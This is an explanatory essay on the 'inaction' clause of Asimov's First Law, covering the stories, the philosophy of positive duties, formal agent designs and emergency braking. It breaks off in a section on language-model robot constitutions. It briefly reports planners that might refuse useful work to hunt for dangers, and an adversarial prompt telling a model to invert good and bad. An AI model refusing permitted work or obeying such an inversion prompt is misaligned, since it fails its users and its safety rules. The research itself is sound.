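# The inaction clause in Asimov's First Law and the duty to prevent harm

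## What the inaction clause says

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules that the American writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) devised for the robots in his science fiction. Engineers in the stories build the Laws into every robot's brain as a safety feature. The First Law, which outranks the others, begins "A robot may not injure a human being". The inaction clause then adds that a robot may not, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. The Third Law requires a robot to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second.

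How seriously Asimov meant the Laws as engineering is debatable. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) describes them as a literary device for showing the flaws in such a system, but in a 1981 magazine column Asimov called them "the only way in which rational human beings can deal with robots". Engineers read him whatever he intended, and Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, judged that the Laws influence working roboticists and software developers, "if only subconsciously". Clarke treated the stories as a long thought experiment in machine design.

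### The wording and its first use

The earliest printed version of the First Law has no inaction clause. The entry for "Law of Robotics" in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes Asimov's story "Liar!", from May 1941, in which a character says the fundamental law of all robots is that they must not injure a human being under any conditions, even if another human orders it. The inaction clause first appeared in print ten months later, in the March 1942 story "Runaround". It may be older, since Asimov dated the Laws to a conversation with his editor, John W. Campbell, in December 1940.

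The wording also changed afterwards. In a 1944 story, a robot may not allow a human being "to be injured". The standard phrase, "come to harm", is broader, because a person can come to harm through cold, hunger or a bad decision without anyone injuring them. In the 1954 novel *The Caves of Steel*, a character states the First Law as the rule that a robot cannot harm a human being, omitting the inaction clause. People still often quote the Law in this shorter and much weaker form.

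The clause's effect is easiest to see in the story that introduced it, *Runaround* (Asimov, 1942). Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, are stranded on Mercury and need selenium to repair the equipment that keeps the sun from killing them. They send a robot nicknamed Speedy to fetch some. Donovan gave the order casually, so the Second Law draws Speedy only weakly towards the selenium pool. Speedy's makers had strengthened its Third Law because the model was expensive, so corrosive gas near the pool drives it away unusually strongly. Speedy gets stuck circling at the distance where the two laws balance, and adding more gas only moves the circle.

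Powell breaks the deadlock by walking out into sunlight that his suit can withstand for about twenty minutes. He reasons that a robot cannot watch a human come to harm "because of his own inaction", and that neither of the lower Laws can override this. Speedy carries him into the shade. An older robot also sets off towards Powell by itself, although its designers had made it unable to move without a rider, and it keeps coming when he orders it to stay away.

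The clause applies in this scene even though the danger to Powell comes from the sun and his own decision to stand in it, not from a robot. Powell cannot release the older robot from its duty, because the Second Law gives way to the whole of the First. A robot must therefore refuse an order to let someone come to harm, just as it must refuse an order to hit them.

### Negative and positive duties

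Philosophers would call the ban on injuring a negative duty, which is a duty not to do something, and the inaction clause a positive duty, which is a duty to do something. A driver has a negative duty not to run into a cyclist. If she comes across a cyclist whom somebody else has knocked down, she has a positive duty to stop and call an ambulance.

People have long asked whether a duty not to cause harm brings with it a duty to prevent harm. According to *Has the sanctity of life law 'gone too far'?*, an analysis of English medical law, Thomas Aquinas considered in the thirteenth century whether the commandment against murder also obliges people to preserve life. His answer was "always, but not in every circumstance". Three centuries later, the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria tried to define those circumstances. He held that people must use ordinary means of preserving life, which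 are common and easy to obtain, unless they impose an excessive burden. Extraordinary means are optional. Asimov's clause makes the duty apply always, without such exceptions. It doesn't specify whose harm counts, how far away the person may be, how likely the harm must be or how great a burden preventing it may impose.

The two duties also differ in their logic, apart from which matters more. (*Medical ethics and the trolley Problem* reports that some philosophers, including James Rachels, have denied that there is much moral difference.) A robot at rest can always obey the ban on injuring people by staying at rest, and it then obeys the ban towards everyone at once, whether there is one person or eight billion. Machines already in the middle of something are an exception, since a surgical robot that freezes halfway through an operation may well injure the patient by stopping.

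Read strictly, the ban may even require this. Clarke observes that a robot in Asimov's stories often cannot act without some risk to a human, so a useful robot has to judge how much risk is tolerable. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* applies the point to a driverless car, which might refuse to shift into gear because leaving the driveway carries some risk of injuring someone. If the ban were its only rule, the car could comply fully by never moving.

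A robot cannot satisfy the inaction clause simply by standing still, because the clause forbids it to let a human come to harm by doing nothing. The clause can also be impossible to obey. If two swimmers are drowning at opposite ends of a lake and a robot has time to reach only one, the other will drown.

| What the robot does | Whom it injures | Who drowns |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on the shore | Nobody | Both swimmers |
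| Goes to the north end | Nobody | The southern swimmer |
| Goes to the south end | Nobody | The northern swimmer |

When a robot can save only one of two drowning swimmers, every option obeys the First Law's ban on injuring humans but violates its inaction clause. The robot has a duty to each swimmer because it could save either one, but it cannot carry out both duties.

"Inaction" in the First Law has to mean failing to take the step that would have prevented the harm, whatever else the robot was doing at the time. The wording also allows "inaction" to mean doing nothing at all, so that a robot busy rescuing the northern swimmer would not be guilty of it towards the southern one. But then a robot could meet its duty to a drowning man by doing any unrelated task, such as mowing the lawn. On the first reading, the lake case is a real conflict, and the Law contains no rule for settling it.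 Asimov's robots have to get one from elsewhere. Clarke quotes a rule that requires a robot to protect the person it is talking to ahead of anyone else, but nothing in the First Law supports that preference.

The clause can also conflict with the ban. In Asimov's first robot story, "Robbie", the robot snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. Clarke takes this as a judgement that a moment's breathlessness is the lesser harm, and few people would disagree. Surgery is a harder case, because the injury is deliberate and much larger. The driverless car paper borrows this example from the machine ethicists Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. A robot that may not cause harm cannot make the first incision, even in an operation that would save the patient's life, yet the clause requires it to operate. Asimov ranked the three laws in numerical order, but he did not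 rank the ban and the clause, which are joined by "or" in one sentence.

### A limit on conduct or a goal for the world

These conflicts arise because the ban covers the robot's own acts, while the inaction clause covers what happens to people. Philosophers call a rule like the ban a side constraint. It forbids the agent to do certain things but does not require the agent to make those things rarer. The inaction clause sets a goal, that humans not come to harm from any source, whether a murderer, a virus, a loose stair carpet or the sun over Mercury.

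The side constraint against injuring people can forbid an act that the goal of preventing harm favours. Bill Hibbard, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), imagines a robot that sees one person about to harm another and may have to choose between harming the attacker and allowing the attack. If the robot has only the side constraint, it may shout or stand in the way, but it may not shoot, whatever the details. If it has only the goal, it must compare outcomes, which requires much more information. Hibbard points out that a shot might miss, wound the attacker or kill him. The goal alone would also favour injuring an innocent bystander if that were the only way to spare two others the same injury, which the side constraint would forbid.

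Researchers who have tried to formalize the First Law for computers have tended to specify its goal. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) starts with an agent whose only preference is to prevent one other agent, the target, from coming to harm. The designer gives the agent a preferred probability distribution over the target's level of harm, *h*, with more probability on low values than on high ones. The agent then chooses actions by their expected free energy, which, roughly speaking, is lower when the expected results fit its preferences better. For *n* people, a list (*h*₁, …, *h*ₙ) replaces the single *h*.

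In this design, the only thing outside the agent that affects its choice is *h*, which measures how badly off the target is, whatever the cause. A broken arm counts the same whether the robot broke it or the target slipped on ice. The formula therefore contains no separate ban on injuring people. It discourages injury only to the extent that injuring people is usually a poor way to keep their harm low.

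*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a simpler version that ran as a demonstration. A person and a robot share a space that contains safe and dangerous objects. When the software predicts that the person is heading for a dangerous spot, a planning module proposes points where the robot could intercept the person. The program then compares these tasks in pairs. One task is better than another under the First Law if it keeps the person further from danger, so this version also judges the robot's options by where the person ends up.

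Unlike Asimov's wording, ranking always leaves the robot something permissible to do, because it only has to pick an option that no other option beats. In the lake case, saving one swimmer beats saving none, so the robot may save one. But Asimov's rule forbids the robot to allow harm, while ranking only requires it to prefer less harm, so a robot that saves the other swimmer and leaves the southern one to drown has fully complied.

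### Clough's couplet

Asimov gave a literary source for the clause. In his memoir *In Memory Yet Green* (1979) he traced it to two lines by the Victorian poet Arthur Hugh Clough (1819–61):

> Thou shalt not kill; but need'st not strive
> Officiously to keep alive

The lines come from Clough's *The Latest Decalogue*, a satire that goes through the Ten Commandments and finds a self-interested way to keep each of them. The poem forbids worshipping graven images "except the currency", recommends going to church on Sunday because it keeps the world friendly, and calls theft pointless because cheating is so lucrative. The couplet on killing likewise describes someone who keeps the letter of the commandment and treats it as permission to let other people die. One of the two surviving manuscripts has four more lines that state the attitude behind the whole list, which is never to labour "more than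 thyself to love thy neighbour".

A memoir published 37 years after the story is imperfect evidence of what Asimov had in mind when he wrote it, but the inaction clause closely fits Clough's satire. A robot that behaved like Clough's respectable citizen would obey the ban on harming people and still watch them drown. The inaction clause forbids this, while the 1941 version of the Law, which contained only the ban, would have allowed it.

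Readers who see the couplet on its own can easily miss the joke and take it as serious advice. The *Bristol Medico-Chirurgical Journal* reprinted *The Latest Decalogue* in full in January 1984, noting that the couplet was well known and often quoted but the rest of the poem was less so. *A Baby Named Louise*, a history of British medical ethics in the summer of 1978, uses the couplet as the heading for its account of how hospitals withheld care from babies born with congenital anomalies. Staff usually did not tube-feed these babies, even when clinical advice would otherwise have favoured it. They also usually withheld antibiotics for infections and often gave sedatives. Some people described the deaths that followed as doctors letting babies die, while others said that doctors had caused them.

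### Four views of the clause

Some readers take Asimov's wording literally and conclude that it creates an unlimited duty. Others argue that machines need a duty to protect people, however it is worded. A more cautious view would limit the duty as morality and law limit a person's duty to rescue. A fourth view would drop the clause and keep the ban on harming people, as Asimov's engineers do in "Little Lost Robot". These views differ on whether causing harm is different from allowing it when the agent is a machine, how much foresight a duty of prevention demands, and whether prevention leads to control over the people it protects. The worry about control grew when Asimov's later Zeroth Law extended the duty to humanity as a whole.

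## The argument that the clause creates a duty without limits

Read literally, the inaction clause leaves a robot no time for the work that people build robots to do. The argument runs as follows:

1. At almost any moment, some human somewhere is about to come to harm that the robot could help to prevent.
2. If the robot does something else instead, it allows that harm through inaction.
3. The First Law forbids this. It makes no exception for harm that is far away, unlikely, years off or expensive to prevent.
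4. Neither an order to do something else nor danger to the robot is an excuse, because the First Law outranks the other two.
5. The robot may therefore do no ordinary work until it has run out of harm to prevent.

Few people would deny that preventable harm is always happening somewhere. The argument mostly depends on how much the words "allow" and "harm" cover.

### What the clause leaves out

The inaction clause mentions only "a human being" and "harm", without limiting the duty to a particular place, time or kind of danger as a lifeguard's contract would. Clarke points out that the Laws give no class of humans priority for protection, not even the robot's owner. A family that buys a robot therefore has no more claim to its protection than a family on another continent. Clarke contrasts this with ordinary information technology, which organisations design for their own benefit.

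The clause also sets no minimum for how bad the harm must be. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* applies the wording to a driverless car and concludes that a literal reading would forbid sudden braking, even to avoid a collision, because the passengers would get whiplash. In Asimov's "Liar!", a mind-reading robot tells people what they want to hear because it counts hurt feelings as injury. If hurt feelings count, the inaction clause also requires a robot to stop people from hurting each other's feelings.

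The clause has no time limit either. A child's diet today may give her heart disease in fifty years, and the clause covers that harm just as it covers a fall down the stairs tonight. It also doesn't specify how likely the harm must be.

The novelist John C. Wright, in a hostile blog post named *I, Robot* after Asimov's 1950 collection, calls the inaction clause an "open-ended duty of good Samaritanism". He asks what a robot would do on hearing that India faced mass starvation. The question is fair, though Wright concedes that Asimov's plots hardly ever raise such problems.

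The Laws don't explain why robots carry on with ordinary work while people elsewhere are in danger. Employers, tiredness and concern for themselves limit how much people help strangers. The nearest equivalents in a robot are the Second Law, which requires obedience, and the Third, which requires self-preservation, but both give way to the First. Clarke noticed that Asimov's robots also seem to follow an unwritten rule to perform the duties for which they were programmed. He ranked this rule below the others, so it can't keep a robot at its work while someone is in danger.

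### The gamma fields at Hyper Base

In Asimov's 1947 story "Little Lost Robot", the clause gets in the way of useful work. The story is set at Hyper Base, a research station on an asteroid where physicists are developing an engine for interstellar travel. Their work sometimes requires a technician to step briefly into a field of gamma rays. A short exposure has no physical effect, and up to half an hour is safe. The base has had only two accidents, neither fatal.

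Whenever a technician stepped into a radiation field, the nearest robot rushed in to drag him out. If the field was very weak, the robot succeeded, and work stopped until the staff had cleared all the robots out of the area. If the field was slightly stronger, the radiation destroyed the robot's brain before the robot reached the technician, and the base lost an expensive machine.

The staff explained to the robots that the exposure was safe, but the robots answered that the man might forget the time and stay for an hour. The staff then pointed out that they were risking their own existence on a "wild off-chance". This had no effect, since the Third Law, which covers self-preservation, ranks below the First Law. Strict orders to keep out of the fields "at whatever cost" failed too, because the Second Law, which requires obedience, also ranks below it.

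General Kallner, who tells the story of the gamma fields, says the base had to either do without robots or change the First Law. The government eventually paid the manufacturer to supply a dozen robots with the Modified First Law, which keeps the ban on harming humans but drops the inaction clause. Dropping the clause turns out to leave a dangerous loophole.

The danger at Hyper Base was small, and the people exposed to it were trained adults who had chosen to be there. A human safety officer would have weighed the chance of a technician losing track of time against the value of the experiment, and might have given him an alarm. The First Law gives no weight to the experiment, so any risk to the technician, however slight, outweighs it.

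Asimov made his robots more rigid than the wording requires. In a later scene, the staff drop a weight towards a seated man ten times, and each time a beam knocks it aside just before it lands. The ordinary robots jump forward at every drop. The company's mathematician, Peter Bogert, says they must have known by the third or fourth drop that the man was safe, but that the First Law forced them to react. A robot that is sure nobody will come to harm could sit still without breaking the clause. The gamma-field robots follow the wording more closely, since a technician might forget the time.

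A story isn't evidence of how real machines would behave, and this one doesn't follow the argument to its conclusion. The robots react to people nearby, but none of them leaves its work to look for someone in greater danger.

### Singer's argument about famine

Philosophers have argued that human beings already have a duty almost this large. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer (1972) wrote about at least nine million refugees from East Bengal, now Bangladesh, left destitute by poverty, a cyclone and a civil war. His first premise is that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. His second is a principle about prevention, which has a strong and a moderate version.

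| Rule | What the agent must prevent | What excuses the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Singer's strong principle | Anything bad | Having to sacrifice something of comparable moral importance |
| Singer's moderate principle | Anything very bad | Having to sacrifice anything morally significant |
| Asimov's inaction clause | Any harm to a human | Nothing stated |

Singer illustrates the principle with a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter very little compared with a child's death. Singer then argues that distance makes no moral difference, so a stranger ten thousand miles away has the same claim on help as a neighbour's child ten yards away, if help can reach both.

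The number of other people who could help makes no difference either. The passer-by must still help even if others are standing round the pond doing nothing. Singer considers the argument that nobody owes more than £5 because £5 from everybody in similar circumstances would be enough for the refugees. He replies that this would follow only if everybody actually gave £5. Most people won't, so a person who gives more will prevent more suffering.

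On the strong principle, people must keep giving until another gift would cause them or their dependants as much suffering as it would relieve. This would leave them nearly as poor as the refugees. Singer accepts this, and also that people ought to be "working full time to relieve great suffering", though they may rest if overwork would make them less effective. He thinks the strong principle is correct and offers the moderate one to show that even a weaker premise would greatly change people's lives. In a later postscript he concedes that the moderate version is too weak, because people can avoid the duty by deciding that, say, fashionable clothes are morally significant.

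Both of Singer's versions excuse people from preventing harm when it would require a large enough sacrifice, but the inaction clause has no such exception. Singer's exception also covers having to do something "wrong in itself", so his principle is compatible with a ban on injuring people. As written, Asimov's clause is therefore more demanding than Singer's principle, which is one of the most demanding in modern moral philosophy.

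Even if engineers added Singer's exception to the clause, it would limit a robot's duty much less than it limits a person's. A human donor eventually reaches the point where giving more would cause too much suffering at home. A robot that needs only electricity and spare parts might never reach that point, although its owners would if the robot gave away their money as well as its time.

Another common reason for limiting human duties also fails for robots. According to Singer, the philosophers Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson held that a basic moral code mustn't go too far beyond what ordinary people can manage, or they will stop obeying it altogether. If society tells people to refrain from murder and also to give away everything they don't need, they may do neither. Singer thinks this is unlikely, and says that what people are willing to give depends heavily on what those around them give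 and expect. Asimov's robots have no choice about obeying the First Law, so a demanding duty to rescue people wouldn't lead them to disobey the ban on harming people.

### One household robot in 1971

Singer's figures allow an estimate of what an hour of housework would have cost. In November 1971, he put the cost of keeping the refugees alive for a year at £464 million. That is about £52 for each of the nine million refugees, or roughly £1 a week.

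If a household robot at that time could earn 50p an hour in a factory (an invented wage) and send the money to a relief fund, the two hours it spent washing up and ironing could instead have kept one refugee for a week. Working day and night, it would earn £4,380 a year, enough to support about 85 people. Its owner could order it to come home, but the First Law duty to protect those people would override the Second Law duty to obey.

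Some housework also prevents harm. A robot that helps a frail man down the stairs has a First Law reason to stay with him, even if nobody ordered it to help. It has the same kind of reason to leave and help the refugees. As with the two drowning swimmers, the Law doesn't determine whether the robot should help him or them, but it does put helping either ahead of the ironing.

Other robots could share the work. Donors had already given about £65 million, and about 91,000 robots working round the clock at 50p an hour could have earned the remaining £399 million in a year. Singer grants that those who give later need only supply what is still lacking, so if the robots could all see how much money was still missing, any additional robot would be free to go home. But it could stay home only if no one else were in preventable danger, and Singer notes that people were also dying of malnutrition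 in many places with no special emergency. The robot would then have to consider road crashes, house fires and untreated illness, including some nearby.

### Negative responsibility

Such a duty is so large because of what the English philosopher Bernard Williams called negative responsibility, the idea that people are just as responsible for what they allow or fail to prevent as for what they bring about themselves. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), he attacks utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most happiness overall. He argues that it commits people to negative responsibility.

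Williams traces this to consequentialism, the wider family of theories that judge acts by the states of affairs they lead to. Suppose a person knows that one outcome will follow if she acts and a worse one if she doesn't. If only outcomes matter, she is responsible for the worse outcome when she chooses not to act, whether nature, chance or another person directly causes it.

In Williams's best-known example, a traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty people. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one. According to Williams, utilitarianism implies that Jim should obviously shoot. On that view, Jim would be responsible for twenty deaths if he refused, even though somebody else would pull the trigger. One of Asimov's robots in Jim's place would break the First Law whatever it did, since shooting would injure a human and refusing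 would violate the inaction clause.

Since the clause covers harm from any source, including other people, anyone can impose a duty on the robot by making a threat. Wright imagines a man who says he will kill himself if his wife leaves him, and asks whether a robot that hears this must stop her from going. Clarke mentions a similar case, in which someone tries to make a robot hurt another person by threatening suicide if it disobeys.

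Williams rejects negative responsibility mainly because it ignores a person's integrity. People have commitments of their own, such as a cause, a career or a hatred of killing, and he thinks a theory goes wrong when it requires them to drop these whenever somebody else's actions change which choice would have the best outcome. This objection is much weaker for an Asimov robot, whose deepest commitments are the Three Laws.

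He treats the size of the duty as a separate problem. He says that utilitarianism seems to imply a "boundless obligation" to improve the world, and that its defenders need to explain where the obligation stops. He also warns against the easy answer that people are responsible only for what belongs to their roles. A machine's role may be a better excuse than a person's, since someone built the machine to fill it. But a designer who wants a robot to stick to its role has to write that into its rules, and Asimov's First Law overrides the robot's assigned role.

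### Whether "allow" sets a limit

A more charitable reader would say that this argument stretches the word "allow". People would say that a prison guard allowed an escape, but not that a shopkeeper in the next town did, even if he could have driven over and blocked the gate. On this reading, the clause covers only harm that the robot is well placed to stop.

Asimov gives this reading some support. In "Little Lost Robot", the staff repeat the test with the falling weight after telling the robots that lethal electric cables lie between them and the man. This time no robot moves. One explains that it would have died on the way without saving him. Clarke takes the story to mean that the First Law stops applying when a robot knows it cannot prevent the harm, so the Third Law can keep it from destroying itself for nothing. He doubts that this follows from the Laws, and attributes it to the robots'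 supposed skill at analysing decisions. He also cites a character in Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* who says the clause really means that a robot may not "knowingly allow" harm.

The least plausible versions of the argument assume that a robot must prevent harm even when it can't. Wright, for example, supposes that a robot would be in an impossible position once it learned that all humans die. But if the robot can do nothing about mortality, it has no duty to prevent death.

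However, a robot is excused only because it can't help, not because the person in danger is someone else's responsibility. The robot at the cables adds that if it had died, it couldn't have saved another human who might later have come to harm, so it is partly preserving itself for future rescues. The robots that died in the gamma fields presumably didn't know they would fail. When the staff later warn the robots that gamma rays will kill them before they can reach anyone, the ordinary ones stay where they are.

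If the duty depends on what a robot knows, it matters whether the robot has to search for harm to prevent. Williams asks in a parenthesis how far utilitarianism requires people to research the possibilities for doing good, including preventing harm, and leaves the question open. Weld and Etzioni (1994) faced the same question in *The First Law of Robotics*, when they wrote part of the First Law into planning software. Their rules stopped a program from, for example, deleting files that had no backup on tape. The rules covered only the program's own actions, and the program didn't have to repair problems that existed when it started.

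Weld and Etzioni considered adding the inaction clause by labelling each rule with the agents whose actions it covered. The label "self" would leave the rule as it was, while "everyone" would make the program try to prevent violations by anybody. They expected users to find this "extremely annoying". Their planner worked in a simplified world where it knew all the relevant facts and nothing changed unless it acted. They warned that in a more realistic world, an agent might refuse useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers it might be able to prevent.

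A designer could avoid this by giving the robot no duty to look. But then the robot could comply by shutting its eyes, or someone could shut them for it. Clarke describes a robot under orders not to move, speak or hear until someone says its name. If the order works, an attacker could use it to disable a robot guard, which would stand by while people came to harm. Asimov doesn't seem to have settled whether the First Law would make the robot act. Looking also carries a risk. A robot that stops to gather more information may discover someone in greater danger, but it may arrive too late to save the person it first saw.

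The charitable reading limits the duty to harm the robot can detect and stop, and engineers keep improving its ability to do both. Singer makes the same point about people. He allows that it may once have made sense to focus on the poor of one's own town, whose needs were easier to judge and meet. Fast communication and transport removed that reason, because relief workers could direct a donor's money to Bengal almost as effectively as to the next street.

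A robot's sensors and network connections would enlarge its duty in the same way. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* defines the people its First Law agent must protect as the humans in the agent's environment. A robot that sees only a kitchen has perhaps four people to protect, but one that receives a city's emergency calls has millions. Skill also enlarges the duty. Clarke notes that a robot with no first-aid training might break an accident victim's spinal cord by moving them. It may do best to leave the victim alone and call for help, whereas a trained robot has to treat them.

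A robot's duties under the clause would grow with its ability to detect and prevent harm. A robot lawnmower with a bump sensor would have hardly any duties and could keep mowing. A robot with medical training and a link to the ambulance service would learn of so many emergencies that it would rarely be available to its owner.

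## The case for giving machines a duty to protect people

Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robot psychologist in "Little Lost Robot", thinks a robot with no duty to protect people would be dangerous, even if it stayed at home and did its chores. She comes to Hyper Base after the staff have brought in robots with the Modified First Law to solve their trouble in the gamma fields. One of these robots has hidden among 62 ordinary ones. Her colleague Peter Bogert considers the modified robots "essentially harmless", and challenges her to name one way such a robot could hurt somebody.

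### The falling weight

In Asimov's story, Calvin answers with the example of a robot holding a heavy weight over a man. The robot may let go because it knows it is strong and quick enough to snatch the weight away before it lands. Once the robot lets go, only gravity acts on the weight, and the robot can change its mind and stand still. The man dies, but the robot has obeyed the Modified First Law throughout, because letting go was safe when the robot did it and the law no longer forbids robots to let people come to harm.

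The trick has two steps, both of which the law allows. The robot first puts someone in danger, which is allowed only because it can still remove the danger. It then leaves the danger in place.

Many ordinary machines do things that would be dangerous if they did not then act to prevent harm. A nursing robot may lower a weak patient into a bath because it can lift him out again. An anaesthetic machine may deliver a drug that stops a patient breathing because it will then breathe for her. A car may approach stationary traffic at sixty miles an hour because it has brakes.

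Bogert calls Calvin's example "an awful stretch of imagination", but he could have made a better reply. A stricter ban would judge the drop by what the robot *will* do next, rather than by what it *could* do, as Calvin does. A robot that already plans to let the weight land knows that letting go will kill the man, so this ban would forbid it to let go.

That still does not address the robot Calvin describes, which changes its mind after letting go. The robot also now has to predict its own later choice, and nothing in the Modified First Law requires it to catch the weight. A cautious robot will refuse to drop the weight, but for the same reason it may refuse to lower the patient into the bath.

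Orders don't solve the problem. The Second Law would make the robot obey an order to catch the weight, but a murderer could order it to drop the weight and then order it to stand still. An ordinary robot would have to refuse the second order, whereas a modified robot would have to obey it.

Calvin asks Bogert to estimate how likely this whole class of response is, without claiming that this particular murder is likely. He finds that the modified robots are less stable than ordinary ones, but that a breakdown is very unlikely and would take extreme circumstances. Her argument doesn't depend on his estimate, because the gap is in the wording of the rule.

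### A duty to remove one's own dangers

A much smaller duty than Asimov's would close the gap. Engineers could keep the ban on injuring people and add that a robot must avert any danger it has created. The robot that dropped the weight would have to catch it, and the nursing robot would have to lift its patient out of the bath, but neither would have to go and relieve a famine it didn't cause.

Weld and Etzioni's planning software had a rule of roughly this kind. Users could list conditions that the program must never disturb, and others that it was allowed to disturb during a task but had to restore afterwards.

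| Situation | Ban on harming only | Ban plus duty to avert own dangers | Full First Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot drops a weight over a man | May stand still | Must catch it | Must catch it |
| A shelf breaks and drops a weight over a man | May stand still | May stand still | Must catch it |
| A child slips in the bath while the robot folds towels nearby | May stand still | May stand still | Must lift her out |
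| The same, but her father left the room because the robot was there | May stand still | Unclear | Must lift her out |

The last case is unclear because the robot hasn't touched the child. However, she is in more danger than if the robot had stayed in its box, because her father would then have stayed with her. It seems reasonable to say the robot's presence helped create the danger. If so, the smaller duty will grow as people rely more on machines for tasks such as minding children, monitoring patients and watching the road. It still won't cover a stranger across town who has never relied on the robot.

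Calvin's argument therefore shows that a robot needs some positive duty, but not that it needs a general duty to rescue people. Anyone who defends the whole inaction clause has to explain what is wrong with the robot that stands still when the shelf breaks.

### Smith, Jones and the child in the bath

The American philosopher James Rachels described a famous pair of cases in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975). Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies. He creeps into the bathroom, drowns the boy and makes it look like an accident. Jones also stands to inherit, and he creeps in with the same plan. But as he enters, the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones is ready to push the boy's head back under, but he doesn't need to, and he watches the boy drown.

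Rachels built the cases with the same motive, aim and result, so that they differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets someone die. If killing were in itself worse than letting die, Jones would have behaved less badly than Smith. Rachels thought he plainly hadn't, and concluded that the bare difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance. He was arguing against a policy of the American Medical Association, which condemned mercy killing but allowed doctors to stop treatment in some cases.

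Critics have replied that one pair of cases can't establish such a general conclusion. Shelly Kagan, in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988), pointed out that a factor that makes no difference in one case may make a large difference in another. Both men are also so wicked that a smaller difference between them would be hard to notice. Jones came to commit murder and was ready to carry it out, so he did more than fail to help.

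A robot in Jones's place would have no inheritance to gain and no murderous plan. Suppose it is folding towels when the child slips. It can see her, recognise that she is drowning and lift her out, and nobody else needs its help. If its only rule is a ban on harming people, it may carry on folding towels instead of rescuing her.

The robot has no malice, so the usual verdict on Jones doesn't carry over to it, and it may not even make sense to call the robot wicked. But the case for a protective duty doesn't need that verdict, because the question is what the robot's designers should build. They can choose between two robots that differ only in whether they would lift the child out. The rescue would take a few seconds and cause little trouble. People in experiments often judge harmful omissions more leniently than harmful acts, but it is hard to imagine a parent who would prefer the robot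 that leaves the child in the water.

Designers are also in a different position from a bystander. Jones decides about one child on one evening, while a company that leaves rescue out of its software decides in advance for every bathroom where its robots work. The company has time to think and is in no danger, so it can't appeal to the fear, surprise or exhaustion that can excuse a person who freezes at the side of a pool.

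This seems to me the best argument for a protective duty, and it is a good one.

But it supports a duty only in cases like the bathroom, where the harm is grave, certain and nearby, and preventing it requires almost no sacrifice. Asimov's clause includes none of these conditions.

### Automatic emergency braking

Engineers have already given millions of machines the task of preventing harm. Automatic emergency braking, for example, uses a camera, radar or both to monitor the road ahead of a car. The software estimates the time to collision by dividing the distance to an obstacle by the car's closing speed. A car doing 40 mph, or about 18 metres a second, will hit a stationary van 30 metres ahead in about 1.7 seconds. The system typically warns the driver first, then applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react. If the driver brakes too gently, it adds force.

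Automatic braking reduces crashes. Jessica Cicchino, a researcher at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, compared the crash records of cars with and without it. In 2017 she found that cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking rear-ended other vehicles about half as often. A warning alone reduced these crashes by 27%. In 2022 she found that systems that detect pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by roughly a quarter, but found no evidence of a benefit on unlit roads at night, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning.

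Figures on false braking are much weaker. In 2022 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of braking for no apparent reason. Complaints don't give a reliable rate, since many drivers never report false braking and some may misjudge what happened. False braking is dangerous because the car behind may not stop in time. Making the system brake earlier will prevent more collisions, but will probably also cause more braking for shadows and metal plates.

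Twenty carmakers have met a voluntary commitment to fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all the vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). A 2024 federal standard requires better performance, but carmakers don't have to meet it yet. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to move the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031 and give small manufacturers until September 2032. The proposal is open to public comment, so the earlier deadlines still stand.

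The standard requires automatic emergency braking to work at up to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian, according to Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. NHTSA justifies the proposed delay with preliminary tests of 2025 models, which had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in poor light. It is also asking for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected stops. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a safety group Perez quotes, calls the delay unnecessary and says it puts road users in further danger.

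Emergency braking shows that a machine can have a protective task without trying to prevent all harm. Its designers have settled most of what Asimov's clause leaves open. The system protects whoever is in the car's path, acts only when a collision is seconds away, and can only warn and brake. It does nothing when a pedestrian collapses on the pavement or another car is about to hit a cyclist, unless its own car is also heading for a collision.

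This makes it better evidence for the smaller duty than for the inaction clause. A moving car is like Calvin's falling weight, and braking is like catching it. The comparison is imperfect because a human driver, not the software, usually creates the danger. But the system still protects people only from the vehicle it is part of.

### Asimov's laws as instructions to AI models

Researchers could not test Asimov's broader wording directly when programmers had to translate it into code. Language models can accept rules written in plain English, so researchers have recently given them the Three Laws and measured the results.

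*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) compares 339 "constitutions", sets of written rules that go into a model's prompt. The Google DeepMind team built test questions from robot camera images, US hospital injury reports and invented dilemmas. Each question describes a situation and an instruction, such as telling a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove on, and the model has to say whether the instruction violates its constitution. The score is the share of answers that match human judgements of which instructions are undesirable.

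The researchers also ran an adversarial version to see how much of the good behaviour came from the written rules. The prompt told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still follow its constitution.

A companion study, *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), used a model to recall decisions by robots and AIs in 824 works of science fiction and suggest alternatives. Three people then labelled the answers to 51 questions drawn from six works, including "Runaround". The main results cover only the 189 answers on which all three agreed, which probably makes the test easier.

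| Test | Model | No constitution | Three Laws |
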